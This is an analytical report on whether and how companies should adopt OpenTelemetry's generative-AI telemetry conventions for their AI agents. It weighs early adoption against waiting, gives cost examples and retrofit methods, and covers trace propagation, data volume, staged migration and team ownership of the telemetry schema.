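None of these controls protects a value that a developer puts in baggage, because baggage travels in the calls themselves and a collector can redact only the telemetry about them. If a developer adds a customer's email address to help with debugging, it could end up in the logs of the file store, the database connector, an MCP server and the outside company that runs the chat service, each with its own access rules and deletion dates. Taking the address out of later requests would not remove it from logs that already contain it.

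AAIF recommends using baggage only for small, low-sensitivity values, such as an environment name or experiment ID. Baggage should not contain prompts, retrieved documents, or the credentials and personal data that OpenTelemetry warns about.

A company can also expose an employee's identity when it passes on the authority behind an action. The Kubernetes proposal puts `user.id` in baggage, which would identify the employee if the value were an email address. An ID such as `del-51` reveals much less, because only the company can look up which employee it refers to. Outsiders could still use it to connect requests from the same task, so the company should remove it from calls that leave its systems unless the recipient needs it.

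## Should an organisation adopt a format before it is finished?

A company building agents today can use the current names from the GenAI conventions in its telemetry and accept that some will change, or it can wait until the names settle. It can't know how long that would take. OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI group in April 2024, according to Greptime, and *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) notes that the conventions were still in Development in November 2026, more than two and a half years later.

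The choice is mainly whether to adopt the format's names, since an organisation can already use OTLP and the `traceparent` header without them. CNCF argues that OpenTelemetry lets organisations change analysis tools without rewriting their code. That is a good reason to use OpenTelemetry's transport, but saved searches and alerts still depend on the names in the data.

### Arguments for adopting early

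*Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, advises companies to "instrument early". It argues that adding instrumentation later costs far more than keeping up with changing conventions. It gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible. A developer who is still building an agent knows the code and will test and release it anyway. Two years later, someone else may have to find the code, learn how it works and arrange a new release just for the telemetry.

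Mishra and Sharad argue that software must record a delegation while the agent is acting, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. Suppose a company adds delegation IDs in March and finds in April that an agent has been copying customer data since January. The records for January and February won't show whose requests the agent was working on, however good the format is by then. This is a strong reason to record delegations early, but a company could use its own field names and convert them later.

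Shared names let a security team write one detection rule for many agents. A rule that detects an agent reading confidential data and then posting a message must recognise both actions in every product. Justin D'Souza, chief executive of Asymptote Labs, says in Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* that the industry has no standard for detection rules because it has no common schema for what agents do. His company develops Beacon, open-source software that converts several coding agents' records into one format, so he has an interest in the argument.

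Bakhda also argues, in *Standardizing AI Observability Before It Breaks*, that when every framework uses its own names for telemetry data, each team has to rebuild its alerts and tests, so the work grows with the number of teams and frameworks. Bakhda works for HoneyHive, which sells software for monitoring agents.

Early users may also influence the standard. An older version of OpenTelemetry's GenAI page encouraged developers to try the conventions and share feedback. In August 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) similarly asked users to test a logging package in real applications before the compatibility guarantees took effect. But using a format alone gives a company little influence. OpenTelemetry's Governance Committee, which sets the project's direction, acknowledges that shaping the conventions requires a long commitment from outsiders. Microsoft, AWS and Google have engineers in the GenAI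 group, according to Bakhda. A company that only installs a library should probably give this argument little weight.

### Arguments for waiting

Much of the case for waiting comes from OpenTelemetry's own documents. Its rules for client software advise against long-term dependence on anything in Development, which the project may change or remove. *Telemetry Stability* adds that unstable instrumentation has no guarantee about its output, so span and attribute names may change without restriction. The older GenAI page that asked for feedback also recommended using the conventions only in "limited non-critical workloads", which hardly describes a security team's main record of what agents do.

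Name changes have already disrupted users of OpenTelemetry's conventions for ordinary software. *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions and How to Avoid Broken Observability*, a conference talk by Gurumurthy and Querel (2025), described how changes to the conventions for web requests and deployments affected customers of Datadog, an observability company. OpenTelemetry's Governance Committee reports that many teams delay or scale back their deployments because of problems such as settings that break between minor versions and updates that are hard to coordinate across thousands of services.

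A poor early choice can also become permanent. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* warns of "version lock-in" if the developers of a framework with built-in instrumentation fall behind OpenTelemetry's updates. Every agent built on that framework then keeps emitting old names. The GenAI conventions' transition rule also keeps old names in use. Some general attributes, such as those beginning with `service.`, appear in so many parts of OpenTelemetry that the project forbids ever changing them.

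The third objection is that a common format may omit what a security team needs most. Forrester advises adopting the conventions early, but says they can't yet show who an agent was "in governance terms" or which business policy applied to it. Mishra and Sharad make the same objection about delegations. A company could complete a large project to adopt the conventions and still be unable to link an action to the authority behind it.

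This is a weak reason to wait, because a company can add its own attributes to a span today. A Stable label would mean only that existing names had stopped changing, so the finished conventions could still lack a delegation ID. The objection is better read as a warning that work will remain after adoption.

### How quickly agents' fields change

HoneyHive has measured how often the fields in agents' telemetry change. Bakhda started with 73,000 field schemas from three customers: a large financial services company, a browser-agent start-up and an e-commerce start-up. A field schema is one named place in the data, such as `config.retry.limit`. If a developer renames that field, an alert that checks it stops working.

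The raw list needed cleaning before it could show anything useful. Bakhda:

- removed the fields that HoneyHive's own software had added
- merged paths that differed only by a position in a list, such as `messages.0.text` and `messages.1.text`
- merged paths that contained a random ID, since each new ID would otherwise count as a new field
- dropped fields that lasted less than a day, which made up 40–60% of the distinct paths at each customer but under 0.5% of the activity

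About 17,000 fields remained. Bakhda measured each one's lifetime from its first appearance to its last:

| Customer | Median lifetime of a field |
|---|---|
| E-commerce start-up | 15 days |
| Browser agent start-up | 17 days |
| Financial services company | 68 days |

Most changes came in bursts that coincided with events at the companies. At the financial services company, two teams connected their agents in consecutive months and added about 1,000 fields between them. Two months later, one team replaced an object that had more than 1,000 keys, so hundreds of fields disappeared and hundreds of new ones appeared in the same month. According to Bakhda, the total number of fields grows when a new team arrives but stays about the same when a team reorganises its code or adopts a new framework, because many fields disappear as others appear. A reorganisation is more dangerous for monitoring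 because existing alerts lose the fields they depend on.

Three customers are too few to show how quickly agents' fields change in general. Bakhda attributes the longer lifetimes at the financial services company to its more formal process, but the study includes only one such company, and its agents also do different work. The method may also understate lifetimes, because it treats the study's end date as the last appearance of any field still in use then, and Bakhda describes no correction for this. HoneyHive also sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and the post ends by describing it.

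The data still supports Bakhda's conclusion that monitoring needs a stable interface, meaning a set of names that stays the same while developers change the agents. An alert that depends on a field lasting 15 days will soon need repair. A company could keep a stable interface by maintaining its own list of names and converting each agent's data to it.

The study doesn't show that OpenTelemetry's official conventions provide that stability. It counted every type of field, including inputs, settings and user properties, many of which no convention would define. It also didn't compare the lifetimes of official `gen_ai` names and custom names in the same agents, which would be a direct test. Adopting a convention was itself a large change at the e-commerce start-up, where more than 1,300 fields from HoneyHive's and OpenTelemetry's conventions appeared in one week. Bakhda recommends the official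 conventions anyway, mainly because large suppliers are converging on them and a private vocabulary would be worse. That is a reasonable judgement about the market, but it doesn't follow from the field lifetimes.

### A cost example

How much work early adoption takes depends heavily on how a company handles later changes to the names. In an example with invented figures, a company plans to build 10,000 agents and expects three revisions of the conventions before they become stable. Adding instrumentation takes one hour per agent during development and four hours afterwards.

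| Policy | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt early and update one central mapping | 10,000 × 1 + 3 × 80 | 10,240 |
| Adopt early and update every agent | 10,000 × 1 + 3 × 10,000 × 0.25 | 17,500 |
| Wait, then retrofit every agent | 10,000 × 4 | 40,000 |

The central mapping is a set of rules, for instance in a collector, that converts old names to new ones. Updating it takes 80 hours per revision, however many agents there are. Without it, even 15 minutes per agent per revision adds 7,500 hours over three revisions. Early adoption still takes far fewer hours than waiting, with or without the mapping. At 15 minutes per agent, it would take 12 revisions to bring the total for early adoption up to 40,000 hours.

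The result depends mostly on the four-hour retrofit time per agent. If a retrofit took less than about 61 minutes per agent, waiting would require less work than even the least laborious form of early adoption, which takes 10,240 hours. A gateway could make retrofits that fast because it records calls without changes to each agent's code. If the gateway took 400 hours to set up and each agent took 15 minutes to connect, waiting would require 2,900 hours of work, less than a third of the early-adoption figure.

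But the company could also install the gateway now. That would take the same 2,900 hours, plus 240 to update the mapping, for a total of 3,140. Waiting would save only those 240 hours, and the company would have no gateway records for the whole period. If retrofitting takes little work, saving work is a weaker reason to adopt early, but the company still has little reason to wait.

Waiting also looks better if many agents are short-lived. If the company retired about three-quarters of its agents before the conventions became stable, it would have to retrofit only the rest, which would take close to 10,240 hours. This could easily happen with pilot projects. The financial services company in HoneyHive's study shut down six in one month.

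The example applies only to agents that the company hasn't built yet. If 10,000 agents are already in use, the company has missed the chance to spend only an hour on each during development. Retrofitting them now would take 40,240 hours, including three updates to the mapping, compared with 40,000 hours later. Forrester's cost argument is therefore much weaker for an existing fleet, where the main reason to act early is to stop losing history.

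#### Evidence on the real cost of a retrofit

There seems to be no published measurement of how many hours per agent a retrofit takes across a real fleet. Some suppliers describe very little work. According to Honeycomb, one method call turns on instrumentation for agents built with the framework Pydantic AI. Elastic's *AI agent observability for Microsoft Foundry* describes adding OpenTelemetry's development kit to an agent and setting two environment variables. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that captures metrics and traces from ordinary Linux applications without changes to their source code. These examples suggest that four hours is too high for some agents, but they cover only the technical step. A company would still have to test and release each changed agent.

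The work is greater when a framework has no instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that each new framework takes "substantial engineering time", because someone has to find where to attach the instrumentation, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output and maintain the instrumentation. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code. A company does this work once per framework, so retrofitting 10,000 agents on three frameworks could take much less work than retrofitting 1,000 agents that each have their own code.

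OTelBench, a test in which AI models add tracing to existing software, is the nearest thing to a measured retrofit. Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry* reports results for 14 models on tasks that its engineers considered easy for a specialist. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 29% of the time. One task asked for minimal tracing in a Java application, with exactly two traces for two login attempts. Quesma's results for this task show no successful attempts by ten of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. A common mistake was to create a third trace when the program started. An attempt cost no more than $0.64 on average, but an engineer still has to do the work if it fails.

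InfoQ (2026) reported the OTelBench results in February. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so success rates may now be much higher. The tasks also involved ordinary services rather than AI agents. A company could get a better estimate by retrofitting 20 of its own agents from different teams and frameworks and recording the hours each one takes, including testing and release.

### Policies between adopting and waiting

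A company can get much of the benefit of adopting a format early without making everything depend on names that may still change. It could keep to one version of the conventions, convert data centrally or require only a few identifiers. These policies work well together.

#### Fix a version

Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability Trial*, from a consultancy, advises teams to pin the version of the conventions that their instrumentation emits. Wang similarly recommends "adoption with version awareness". A company that pins the version decides when the names change and can update its alerts at the same time.

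A company may not be able to use the same version everywhere. Honeycomb (2026) announced in May that its platform supports version 1.40.0, but its own example with Pydantic AI produces telemetry that only partly follows version 1.37.0. Instrumentation can attach a schema URL, a web address that identifies the version its data follows, which helps when a company's systems use several versions. The conventions have moved to a new repository that had no release as of August, so for anything added since the move, the company would have to record the exact commit (saved state) it used.

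Keeping the names fixed is also safer than freezing the software that emits them. Under OpenTelemetry's versioning rules, bug and security fixes may go only into the latest minor version of its development kit, so a company that never upgrades could miss them. The Governance Committee wants to separate the stability of instrumentation from that of the conventions, which should make it easier to update one without the other.

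#### Convert centrally

Central conversion lets agents keep emitting different names while analysts search for only one set. HoneyHive does this as data arrives, and Beacon does it in a collector on the developer's computer. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's collector also gained features for normalising GenAI telemetry, according to Datadog (2026).

The company still has to maintain the mapping. OpenTelemetry designed schema files to describe changes between versions so that software could convert names automatically, but it currently has a moratorium on relying on them for stability. The files can describe only renamed items, so they couldn't have handled version 1.37 of the GenAI conventions, which changed the structure of messages as well as names. In May the project accepted a proposal for a second version of the schema format, which may eventually help.

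Some differences between frameworks are structural. Bakhda notes that some frameworks record a tool call as a child of the model call, while others record it as a sibling. Renaming attributes won't make those traces match, so a rule that looks for a tool call under a model call would miss the calls recorded as siblings.

A mistake in a central mapping affects every agent at once. The company can limit the damage by testing each change on runs with known results and by keeping the original data for a few weeks, so it can convert the data again after fixing the mistake.

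#### Require a small core of identifiers

A company can also require a few identifiers and leave the rest of the vocabulary optional. Sharma and Shah propose carrying delegation and correlation identifiers through existing trace and baggage mechanisms, and describe the goal as "extension rather than replacement". The Governance Committee wants OpenTelemetry to define core conventions that other organisations can extend, which is compatible with this proposal.

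Going by Mishra and Sharad's model, the core should contain the delegation ID and its parent, the agent's identity, the trace and span IDs, and a basic action such as `read` or `share`. Adding a token ID would link the record to the identity system's log. Few of these fields depend on the GenAI conventions, so most changes to `gen_ai` names wouldn't affect them. The company can give the delegation fields its own prefix, as in `example.delegation.id`, so that they can't clash with official names added later. It would also have to define who may create an ID and what to record when there is none.

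In the invented example, adding the core at 15 minutes per agent would take 2,500 hours. If only the 2,000 agents with access to sensitive data later needed a full four-hour retrofit, the total would be 10,500 hours, close to the time needed to adopt everything early. If all 10,000 agents needed it, the total would be 42,500 hours, more than waiting would take. The core saves time only if it is enough for most agents, but in both cases it preserves the links that nobody could reconstruct later.

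For new agents, the best policy is to require the core identifiers from the start, emit a fixed version of the GenAI names wherever the framework supports them, and write security rules only against centrally converted data. If the official names later change, the organisation would then have to update one mapping instead of thousands of agents. Among agents already in use, those that can reach confidential data or act outside the company should get the core identifiers first, while low-risk agents can reasonably wait for their next release.

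## Why is it technically hard to add a standard to agents already deployed?

Before a company can add even the core identifiers to its existing agents, it has to find them. They run in four main types of place, and the company has a different amount of control in each:

| Where agents run | Where to look for them | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' laptops | Device-management software | Settings, and sometimes hooks |
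| Build systems, which test and package code | Pipeline configuration files | The pipeline and its settings |
| The company's own cloud | Deployment records and service accounts | Everything, including the code |
| Suppliers' products | Contracts and administration pages | Only the export settings that the supplier offers |

Some hosted services give customers more control than the last row suggests. Microsoft's Foundry runs hosted agents in containers that hold the customer's own code. Elastic points out that the customer can therefore choose the instrumentation, even though Microsoft manages the container.

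Other agents are not on any list. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half had found unknown agents and also reported high confidence (82 + 68 − 100 = 50). Some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation environments, which 51% named.

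*Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the survey had 418 responses and that Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, commissioned it. Malwarebytes' ThreatDown also found more AI tools than expected at 74% of organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026). Among companies that had predicted five or fewer, 30% found at least 16. But "AI tools" is a broader category than agents, and both vendors benefit from the impression that customers have lost track of what they run.

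These figures are shares of organisations, so they don't show how many agents a typical company runs. Forecasts of future agent numbers may help with planning storage, but a retrofit needs a list of the agents that exist today.

A company can build that list by combining several partial ones. The same agent may appear under a different name in each, as the sales agent does, so someone has to match the names before counting. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of how many agents are still missing. Suppose the identity system lists 400 agents, the network logs contain 300, and 240 appear in both. The identity system therefore lists 80% of the agents in the network logs. If it also lists 80% of the whole fleet, the fleet has 500 agents. The two lists combined contain 460, which leaves about 40 unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. For agents, the estimate is probably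 too low, because an agent that someone set up informally is likely to be missing from both lists.

### Five ways to add telemetry

Once a company has found an agent, it can choose among five methods:

| Method | Records | Misses | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the agent | Anything the agent's software knows, including the delegation | Whatever the developer leaves out | Each agent's code, followed by tests and a release |
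| Automatic instrumentation | Model and tool calls in supported frameworks | The company's own concepts, and unsupported frameworks | Packages or settings, usually followed by a restart or rebuild |
| Kernel-level capture with eBPF | Network and database calls in supported protocols | The agent's purpose and most events inside its process | The Linux machine |
| Gateway | Each tool call routed through it, and the credential used | Local actions and calls by other routes | Tool addresses, credentials and network rules |
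| Conversion in a collector | Only what agents already emit | Anything they never recorded | Central rules |

#### Code and automatic instrumentation

Adding recording code to the agent itself gives the best record. The software that starts `year-comparer` can attach `del-52` to the sub-agent's query because it can identify the task the sub-agent is working on. AGNTCY's *Observability SDK* reduces the editing required by using decorators, which are short labels that a developer puts on a function so that a library records each time the function runs. Someone still has to choose the functions and release the changed agent, which may take longer than adding the labels if the original developer has left.

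Automatic instrumentation avoids most of that editing. Some tools wrap a program's calls while it runs, which Quesma warns often produces noisy data. The added instrumentation may also record each call twice if the framework already emits its own spans. Other tools add the telemetry code when a developer builds the program. OpenTelemetry released version 1 of such a tool for Go programs in 2026, and recommends it when a company can rebuild an application but doesn't want to change its code. For facts specific to the business, such as a delegation ID, OpenTelemetry recommends manual instrumentation. A company can use both.

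#### Capture from the operating system

If a company can't rebuild an agent, it may still be able to observe it from outside with eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the operating system's kernel. Every application relies on the kernel to open files or use the network. TechTarget's *Zero-code Kubernetes observability with eBPF demo* explains how eBPF collects telemetry. When an application queries a database, an eBPF program attached to that operation can record it, whatever language the application is written in. Encrypted traffic is unreadable by the time it reaches the network, so the eBPF program attaches to the application's encryption library and reads the data there.

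OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI), which began as a Grafana project, reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October 2026, as OpenTelemetry announced. It can be added without restarting the application. According to OpenTelemetry's documentation, it can trace calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls through AWS Bedrock, and MCP messages.

OBI weakens Kovrr's claim that only an agent's own telemetry covers the moment when the agent acts. Kovrr's main example is network inspection, which shows the same encrypted traffic to the model whatever the agent does next. OBI can read some of those calls before encryption. But it mainly supports network protocols, databases and model services, so a coding agent could edit a local file without leaving an OBI record.

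In the sales task, OBI might record both customer queries, but it has a more basic limit: it can't identify which agent made each one, because both agents run in one process and the name `year-comparer` exists only inside it. The documentation recommends language-level instrumentation for application-specific attributes and business events, which include most of what identity and security teams are missing.

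OBI also requires Linux with a fairly recent kernel, and either full administrator rights or a set of specific privileges. It therefore can't run on macOS laptops, and a supplier is unlikely to let a customer install it on a shared server. The compatibility promise of version 1.0.0 covers only the telemetry that OpenTelemetry has marked as stable. One known problem is that application metrics can stay missing after a container restarts. One user of earlier versions also reported child spans that began before their parents, which would confuse an analyst who relies on times to order events.

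#### A gateway

A gateway can record calls and check credentials for agents whose code the company doesn't want to change. The company has to point each agent at the gateway instead of at the tools, issue credentials that the gateway accepts, and block direct access to the tools. Redirecting an agent is simple when it reads its tool addresses from a settings file, but harder when a developer wrote them into the code.

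The gateway handles only tool calls that leave the agent's process. It wouldn't record the sales agent starting `year-comparer`, and it couldn't tell the two agents' queries apart while they share a token. It would also miss a shell command that a coding agent runs on a laptop, unless the agent has to request the command through the gateway.

### Beacon on laptops and in build systems

Beacon, the open-source converter from Asymptote Labs, combines several methods to cover coding agents. Help Net Security describes how it works on a developer's computer:

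1. It searches the computer for agents that it supports.
2. It configures agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which can already export OpenTelemetry data, to send that data to a collector on the same computer.
3. For Cursor, it installs hooks that report prompts, tool calls, commands, approvals and file edits, where Cursor makes these available.
4. The collector converts both types of input into one JSON event log.
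5. A local dashboard displays the log, and the company can also forward it to its SIEM.

The first step makes Beacon useful for inventory as well as telemetry, though it can find only supported agents on computers where someone has installed Beacon. Beacon can also collect telemetry from build systems and cloud agents. For Claude Cowork, an administrator has to turn on the export in Anthropic's console and provide a collector reachable over the public internet. A company that keeps its collectors on a private network would have to open one to outside traffic and protect it.

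Beacon records prompts and other content by default, unlike instrumentation that follows the GenAI conventions. A company can choose a retention mode that omits prompts, command output and file changes, or one that redacts content on the computer first. It should choose before installing Beacon widely, because sensitive text could otherwise reach the log on the first day.

The public version doesn't monitor the kernel or other processes, collect shell history or generally attribute the use of credentials. A company would need endpoint security software to check what a recorded command did, as in Elastic's rollout. It would also need another data source to link an action to the token used for it.

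### What conversion can't restore

AGNTCY expects companies to have agents that follow different schemas, because multi-agent systems have no universal schema. It describes using an OpenTelemetry collector as a translator that renames attributes, maps one schema to another and removes sensitive values, without requiring changes to the agents.

A rule that replaces the old name for a model's provider could look like this:

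```
set(span.attributes["gen_ai.provider.name"],
    span.attributes["gen_ai.system"])
  where span.attributes["gen_ai.provider.name"] == nil
delete_key(span.attributes, "gen_ai.system")
```

The first statement copies the value if the new attribute is empty, and the second deletes the old attribute. The rule is written in the OpenTelemetry Transformation Language, which reached version 1 on 27 October 2026. OpenTelemetry (2026) promises to keep the language's syntax and standard functions compatible throughout version 1.x, so a company's rules can be more stable than the attribute names they convert.

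Companies don't have to write every conversion rule themselves. According to Datadog, a collector component called `gen_ai_normalizer` converts the names used by OpenInference and OpenLLMetry to the official ones. Arize has also proposed donating OpenInference's instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry, which could eventually reduce the need for conversion.

The condition in the first statement matters because different versions of a product may use different attribute names. In April, Niemi's events from Claude Code recorded the tool under Anthropic's own attribute name. Honeycomb's documentation describes Claude Code as setting `gen_ai.tool.name` and several other official attributes itself, but also gives it as an example of telemetry that may need remapping. A converter written for only one set of names could overwrite a correct value with an empty or outdated one.

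Some facts are beyond any such rule:

| Fact missing from a span | Can a converter add it? |
|---|---|
| Provider, recorded under an old name | Yes, by renaming it |
| Deployment environment | Yes, if every agent using that collector runs in the same environment |
| Agent's name, recorded on the parent span | Yes, if the parent arrives in time |
| File name, when nobody captured the tool's arguments | No |
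| Delegation, when nobody recorded one | No |

A converter has only the recorded data, so Mishra and Sharad's proof applies to it too. It could guess the delegation, for example by choosing the employee's most recent request, but an investigator couldn't then tell the guess from a recorded fact. It should instead write "unknown", as the gateway in Mishra and Sharad's model does, and mark any value it infers. Metrics such as AGNTCY's "task delegation accuracy" also depend on agents recording what they delegated, which a converter can't do for them.

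### Where traces break

Even if each component records its own work correctly, an analyst may not be able to connect the records. DZone's *Part 3*, a tutorial from October 2026, gives an example with an open-source agent called Goose, a gateway and a server that provides tools. When a user asks Goose to investigate a customer's problem, it lists the available tools, looks up the customer and then checks the health logs for the customer's region. Without tracing, the access logs contain separate web requests, with nothing linking them to one task. If one step takes 12 seconds instead of 0.2, an engineer can't tell whether the gateway, the server or a system behind it caused the delay.

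To solve this, the tutorial has the gateway record a span for each request and pass `traceparent` to the server. AGNTCY describes a similar problem between agents. If developers instrument each agent separately, each produces its own trace tree, and the trees stay separate until the agents pass identifiers to one another.

In a large fleet, small failure rates add up. Suppose the sales agent hands its comparison to a sub-agent through a queue. A trace then has to survive six hops:

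1. chat application to sales agent
2. sales agent to queue
3. queue to `year-comparer`
4. `year-comparer` to gateway
5. gateway to MCP server
6. MCP server to database connector

If each hop independently preserves the context with probability *p*, the whole chain stays intact with probability *p*⁶:

| Context preserved at each hop | Chains that stay intact | Average fragments per chain |
|---|---|---|
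| 99% | 94% | 1.06 |
| 95% | 74% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 26% | 2.2 |

If each hop works 95% of the time, about a quarter of the chains would still break, so a team that tests only one hop may overestimate how close it is to finishing. To keep 90% of the chains intact, each hop would have to work about 98.3% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. A queue that drops the context usually does so for every message, and an old MCP server may never read it. If five hops each pass on the context 99% of the time and a sixth does so only 50% of the time, about 48% of chains keep it from end to end. Replacing the faulty component with one that works 99% of the time would raise that to 94%, far more than small improvements to the other five would. Engineers should measure each hop separately, for instance by sending test requests with a known trace ID and checking where it disappears.

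OBI can pass trace context between services without changes to their code, though OpenTelemetry lists extra requirements and limits for this feature. A delegation ID has to be passed along the same chain separately. A component may preserve `traceparent` but drop the custom field that carries the delegation ID, so a complete trace may still be missing part of the record of authority.

### Data volume and metric values

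Retrofitting every agent at once can also overload the systems that receive the data. Take an invented fleet of 100,000 agents, each of which produces 200 records a day. Since the sales task has 12 spans, that is about 17 such tasks per agent. The fleet produces 20 million records a day:

| Content of each record | Size | Per day | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 2 KB | 40 GB | 3.6 TB |
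| With prompts, arguments and results | 50 KB | 1 TB | 90 TB |

Storage volume depends much more on the content kept than on the number of records. If the company kept content for only 5% of records and metadata for the rest, it would store 88 GB a day, less than a tenth of the full amount. Searchable copies and indexes would add to all these figures.

Snowflake argues that agents produce longer traces and larger spans than traditional applications, and that teams sample or drop data because of the rising costs. Snowflake is preparing a product to store these traces, so it has reason to emphasise the problem. The table supports its point about large spans, at least for companies that capture content.

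Metrics can run into a different limit. A monitoring system stores a separate series of numbers for each combination of labels on a metric, and the number of combinations is called the metric's cardinality. If the company counts tool calls by tool and by outcome, with 20 tools and two outcomes, it needs 40 series.

If an engineer adds the agent's ID as a label and each of the 100,000 agents uses five tools, the number of series rises to 100,000 × 5 × 2, or 1 million. If each series reports once a minute, the system receives 1.44 billion values a day from this one metric. That is 72 times the number of records the agents produce, which the metric was supposed to summarise.

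A conversation ID is even less suitable as a label. If the fleet starts a million conversations a day, it creates at least a million new series daily, and most receive no more useful data after the conversation ends. Sampling traces doesn't reduce the number of series, because the system creates one for each distinct label value however many traces it keeps.

The remedy is to put agent, conversation and delegation IDs on spans and events, and label metrics only with values from short lists, such as the tool, the outcome or the team. OBI's documentation lists such low-cardinality metrics as a feature because they reduce costs.

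### Moving to the new format in stages

A company with working alerts can't safely switch 100,000 agents to new field names overnight. A staged migration keeps the old format in use until the new one has passed a comparison against it.

**A company can emit both formats during the migration.** The official opt-in setting replaces the old GenAI names, but a collector can add the new names and keep the old ones. In the conversion rule above, the company would leave out the second statement, `delete_key`, until the migration ends. Some instrumentation can also write both sets of names itself. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes this "dual-write" conversion in OpenInference, which has a setting for adding the official names.

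Writing both names on one span adds only the repeated values, while sending two separate copies of each record would double the volume. For the invented fleet, a four-week overlap would add about 1.1 TB without content and 28 TB with it. The company should therefore migrate one group of agents at a time and avoid sending the same content twice.

**Compare them.** The company runs tasks with known steps and checks both versions of the record. For 1,000 runs of the sales task, an invented comparison might give:

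| Count | Old format | New format | Possible cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the main agent | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Tool calls | 4,000 | 8,000 | The new search counts spans from both the agent and the MCP server |
| Model calls with a token count | 6,000 | 4,200 | One framework still uses another name for tokens |
| Sub-agents linked to a parent | 1,000 | 700 | Some sub-agents start without the trace context |

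Matching totals can hide errors, since 100 missing calls and 100 duplicates cancel out. The company should also compare individual calls, using an ID that appears in both versions. Any differences may come from errors in the old format rather than the new one.

To move its alerts to the new standard, the company writes a new version of each one and runs it silently beside the old one. Real misuse may be too rare to trigger either version during the overlap, so a test agent should perform the forbidden action on purpose, such as reading a marked file and then posting a message. The new alert replaces the old one once it has caught the test cases and raises acceptably few false alarms.

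Before a company retires the old format, it has to check which saved searches and reports still use the old names. Stored records keep those names, so a search that covers last year may need the conversion rules long after the agents have changed. Suppliers' agents may never change, in which case the company has to keep converting their data.

Even upgrading the instrumentation can require a smaller version of this process. According to Coralogix's *OBI changelog* (2026), an early October release, weeks before version 1.0.0, stopped emitting several span attributes by default. One of them was `service.peer.name`, which some maps of connections between services rely on. A company that upgraded without checking could have lost connections from its map while every service kept working. OpenTelemetry advises users who move to OBI's new configuration format to test it on one instance first.

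The official GenAI names could also change again. In May, Greptime found no public timeline for making them stable. A company should keep its comparison tests after the first migration because it may need them for another.

### OpenTelemetry's trial of agents that write instrumentation

If a framework has no instrumentation, someone has to write it before any agent built on it can emit the new format. On 12 November 2026, OpenTelemetry described a trial in which a team of AI agents does much of this work:

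1. The agents inspect the framework to find suitable places to attach the instrumentation.
2. They propose a plan that matches the framework's operations to the GenAI conventions.
3. Engineers review the plan.
4. The agents write the code and use Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for working with its conventions, to check the telemetry that it emits.
5. Engineers review the finished code before accepting it.

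Reviewing the plan matters because a mistake in it could affect every span. For example, if an agent treats a CrewAI crew as a single agent instead of a workflow, the resulting spans could all have valid names and still describe the wrong thing.

Arize's conformance test runs OpenInference's instrumentation against simulated model services that give predictable responses, sends the resulting traces to Weaver and lists which official attributes are present or missing. This is a good way to catch misspelt or forgotten attributes. However, a sub-agent's span could pass with its parent's name in `gen_ai.agent.name`, because the test checks only that the attribute is present. The tests therefore also need tasks whose correct traces engineers already know.

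OpenTelemetry's summary of the trial gives no success rate, number of frameworks or hours saved. It suggests that the procedure is sensibly designed, but doesn't show that it reduces the work. Useful results would include the share of code that engineers accepted, the time they spent correcting it and the errors they found after the telemetry had passed Weaver's checks.

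## Who has to agree, and who could require it?

Even if AI agents could write all the missing instrumentation, people would still have to test it, release it and pay to store what it records. In the company with the sales agent, different teams do these jobs, and the team that does most of the work gets little of the benefit.

### Who pays and who benefits

The sales agent's developers already have a trace for debugging. Adding delegation IDs and giving `year-comparer` its own credential would mainly help the security team. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developers own 50 agents and need four hours to retrofit each one, or 200 hours in total. The security team investigates 60 alerts a year about those agents, and joined records would save it ten hours per alert. The company would recover the 200 hours within four months. But the developers' manager sees only 200 hours taken from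 new features, so they have good reason to delay the retrofit.

The security team asks for the data, but the operations team often pays to store it. Prompts and results take up far more space than metadata, and a team that doesn't pay for storage has little reason to request only the content it needs. The company could have operations pay for storing metadata and charge the storage of prompts and results to whichever team requests them.

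The identity team may spend the least, but it can delay everyone else. The sales agent shares `svc-analytics` with three other pieces of software, and no change to its code will give it its own account. Separate accounts would give the identity team more to review and close, but it should still go first, because developers who add telemetry under the shared account will probably have to change their agents again later.

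A platform team, which builds tools for other developers, can reduce the work involved by maintaining the gateway and a shared instrumentation library. The identity team can then require good records by issuing a production credential only after an agent's test run has produced the core identifiers. Existing agents would have to pass the same test when their credentials are renewed, which spreads the work over many months. Some teams might borrow another agent's credential to avoid the test, so the company needs a quick way to grant temporary exceptions.

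### Decisions that need a named owner

In February 2026, Forrester polled 47 technology vendors about products for governing agents, and 92% had put a named manager or team in charge of this work. But Forrester concludes that integrating the various standards "is nobody's job yet". A company that wants joined records has to give that job to someone internally.

One team should own the schema, the list of fields and their definitions. The operations team is a natural choice if it runs the collector, but the identity and security teams should still define the fields they supply. Their help is essential because, as Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) points out, identity, data sensitivity and policy have to come from outside the trace.

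The schema's owner should also approve changes. A team can usually add an optional field without breaking anyone's alerts, so a notice is enough. Renaming or removing a field, which was common in HoneyHive's study, needs agreement from everyone whose searches use it. The company should set a deadline for objections, or one slow team could delay a release for months.

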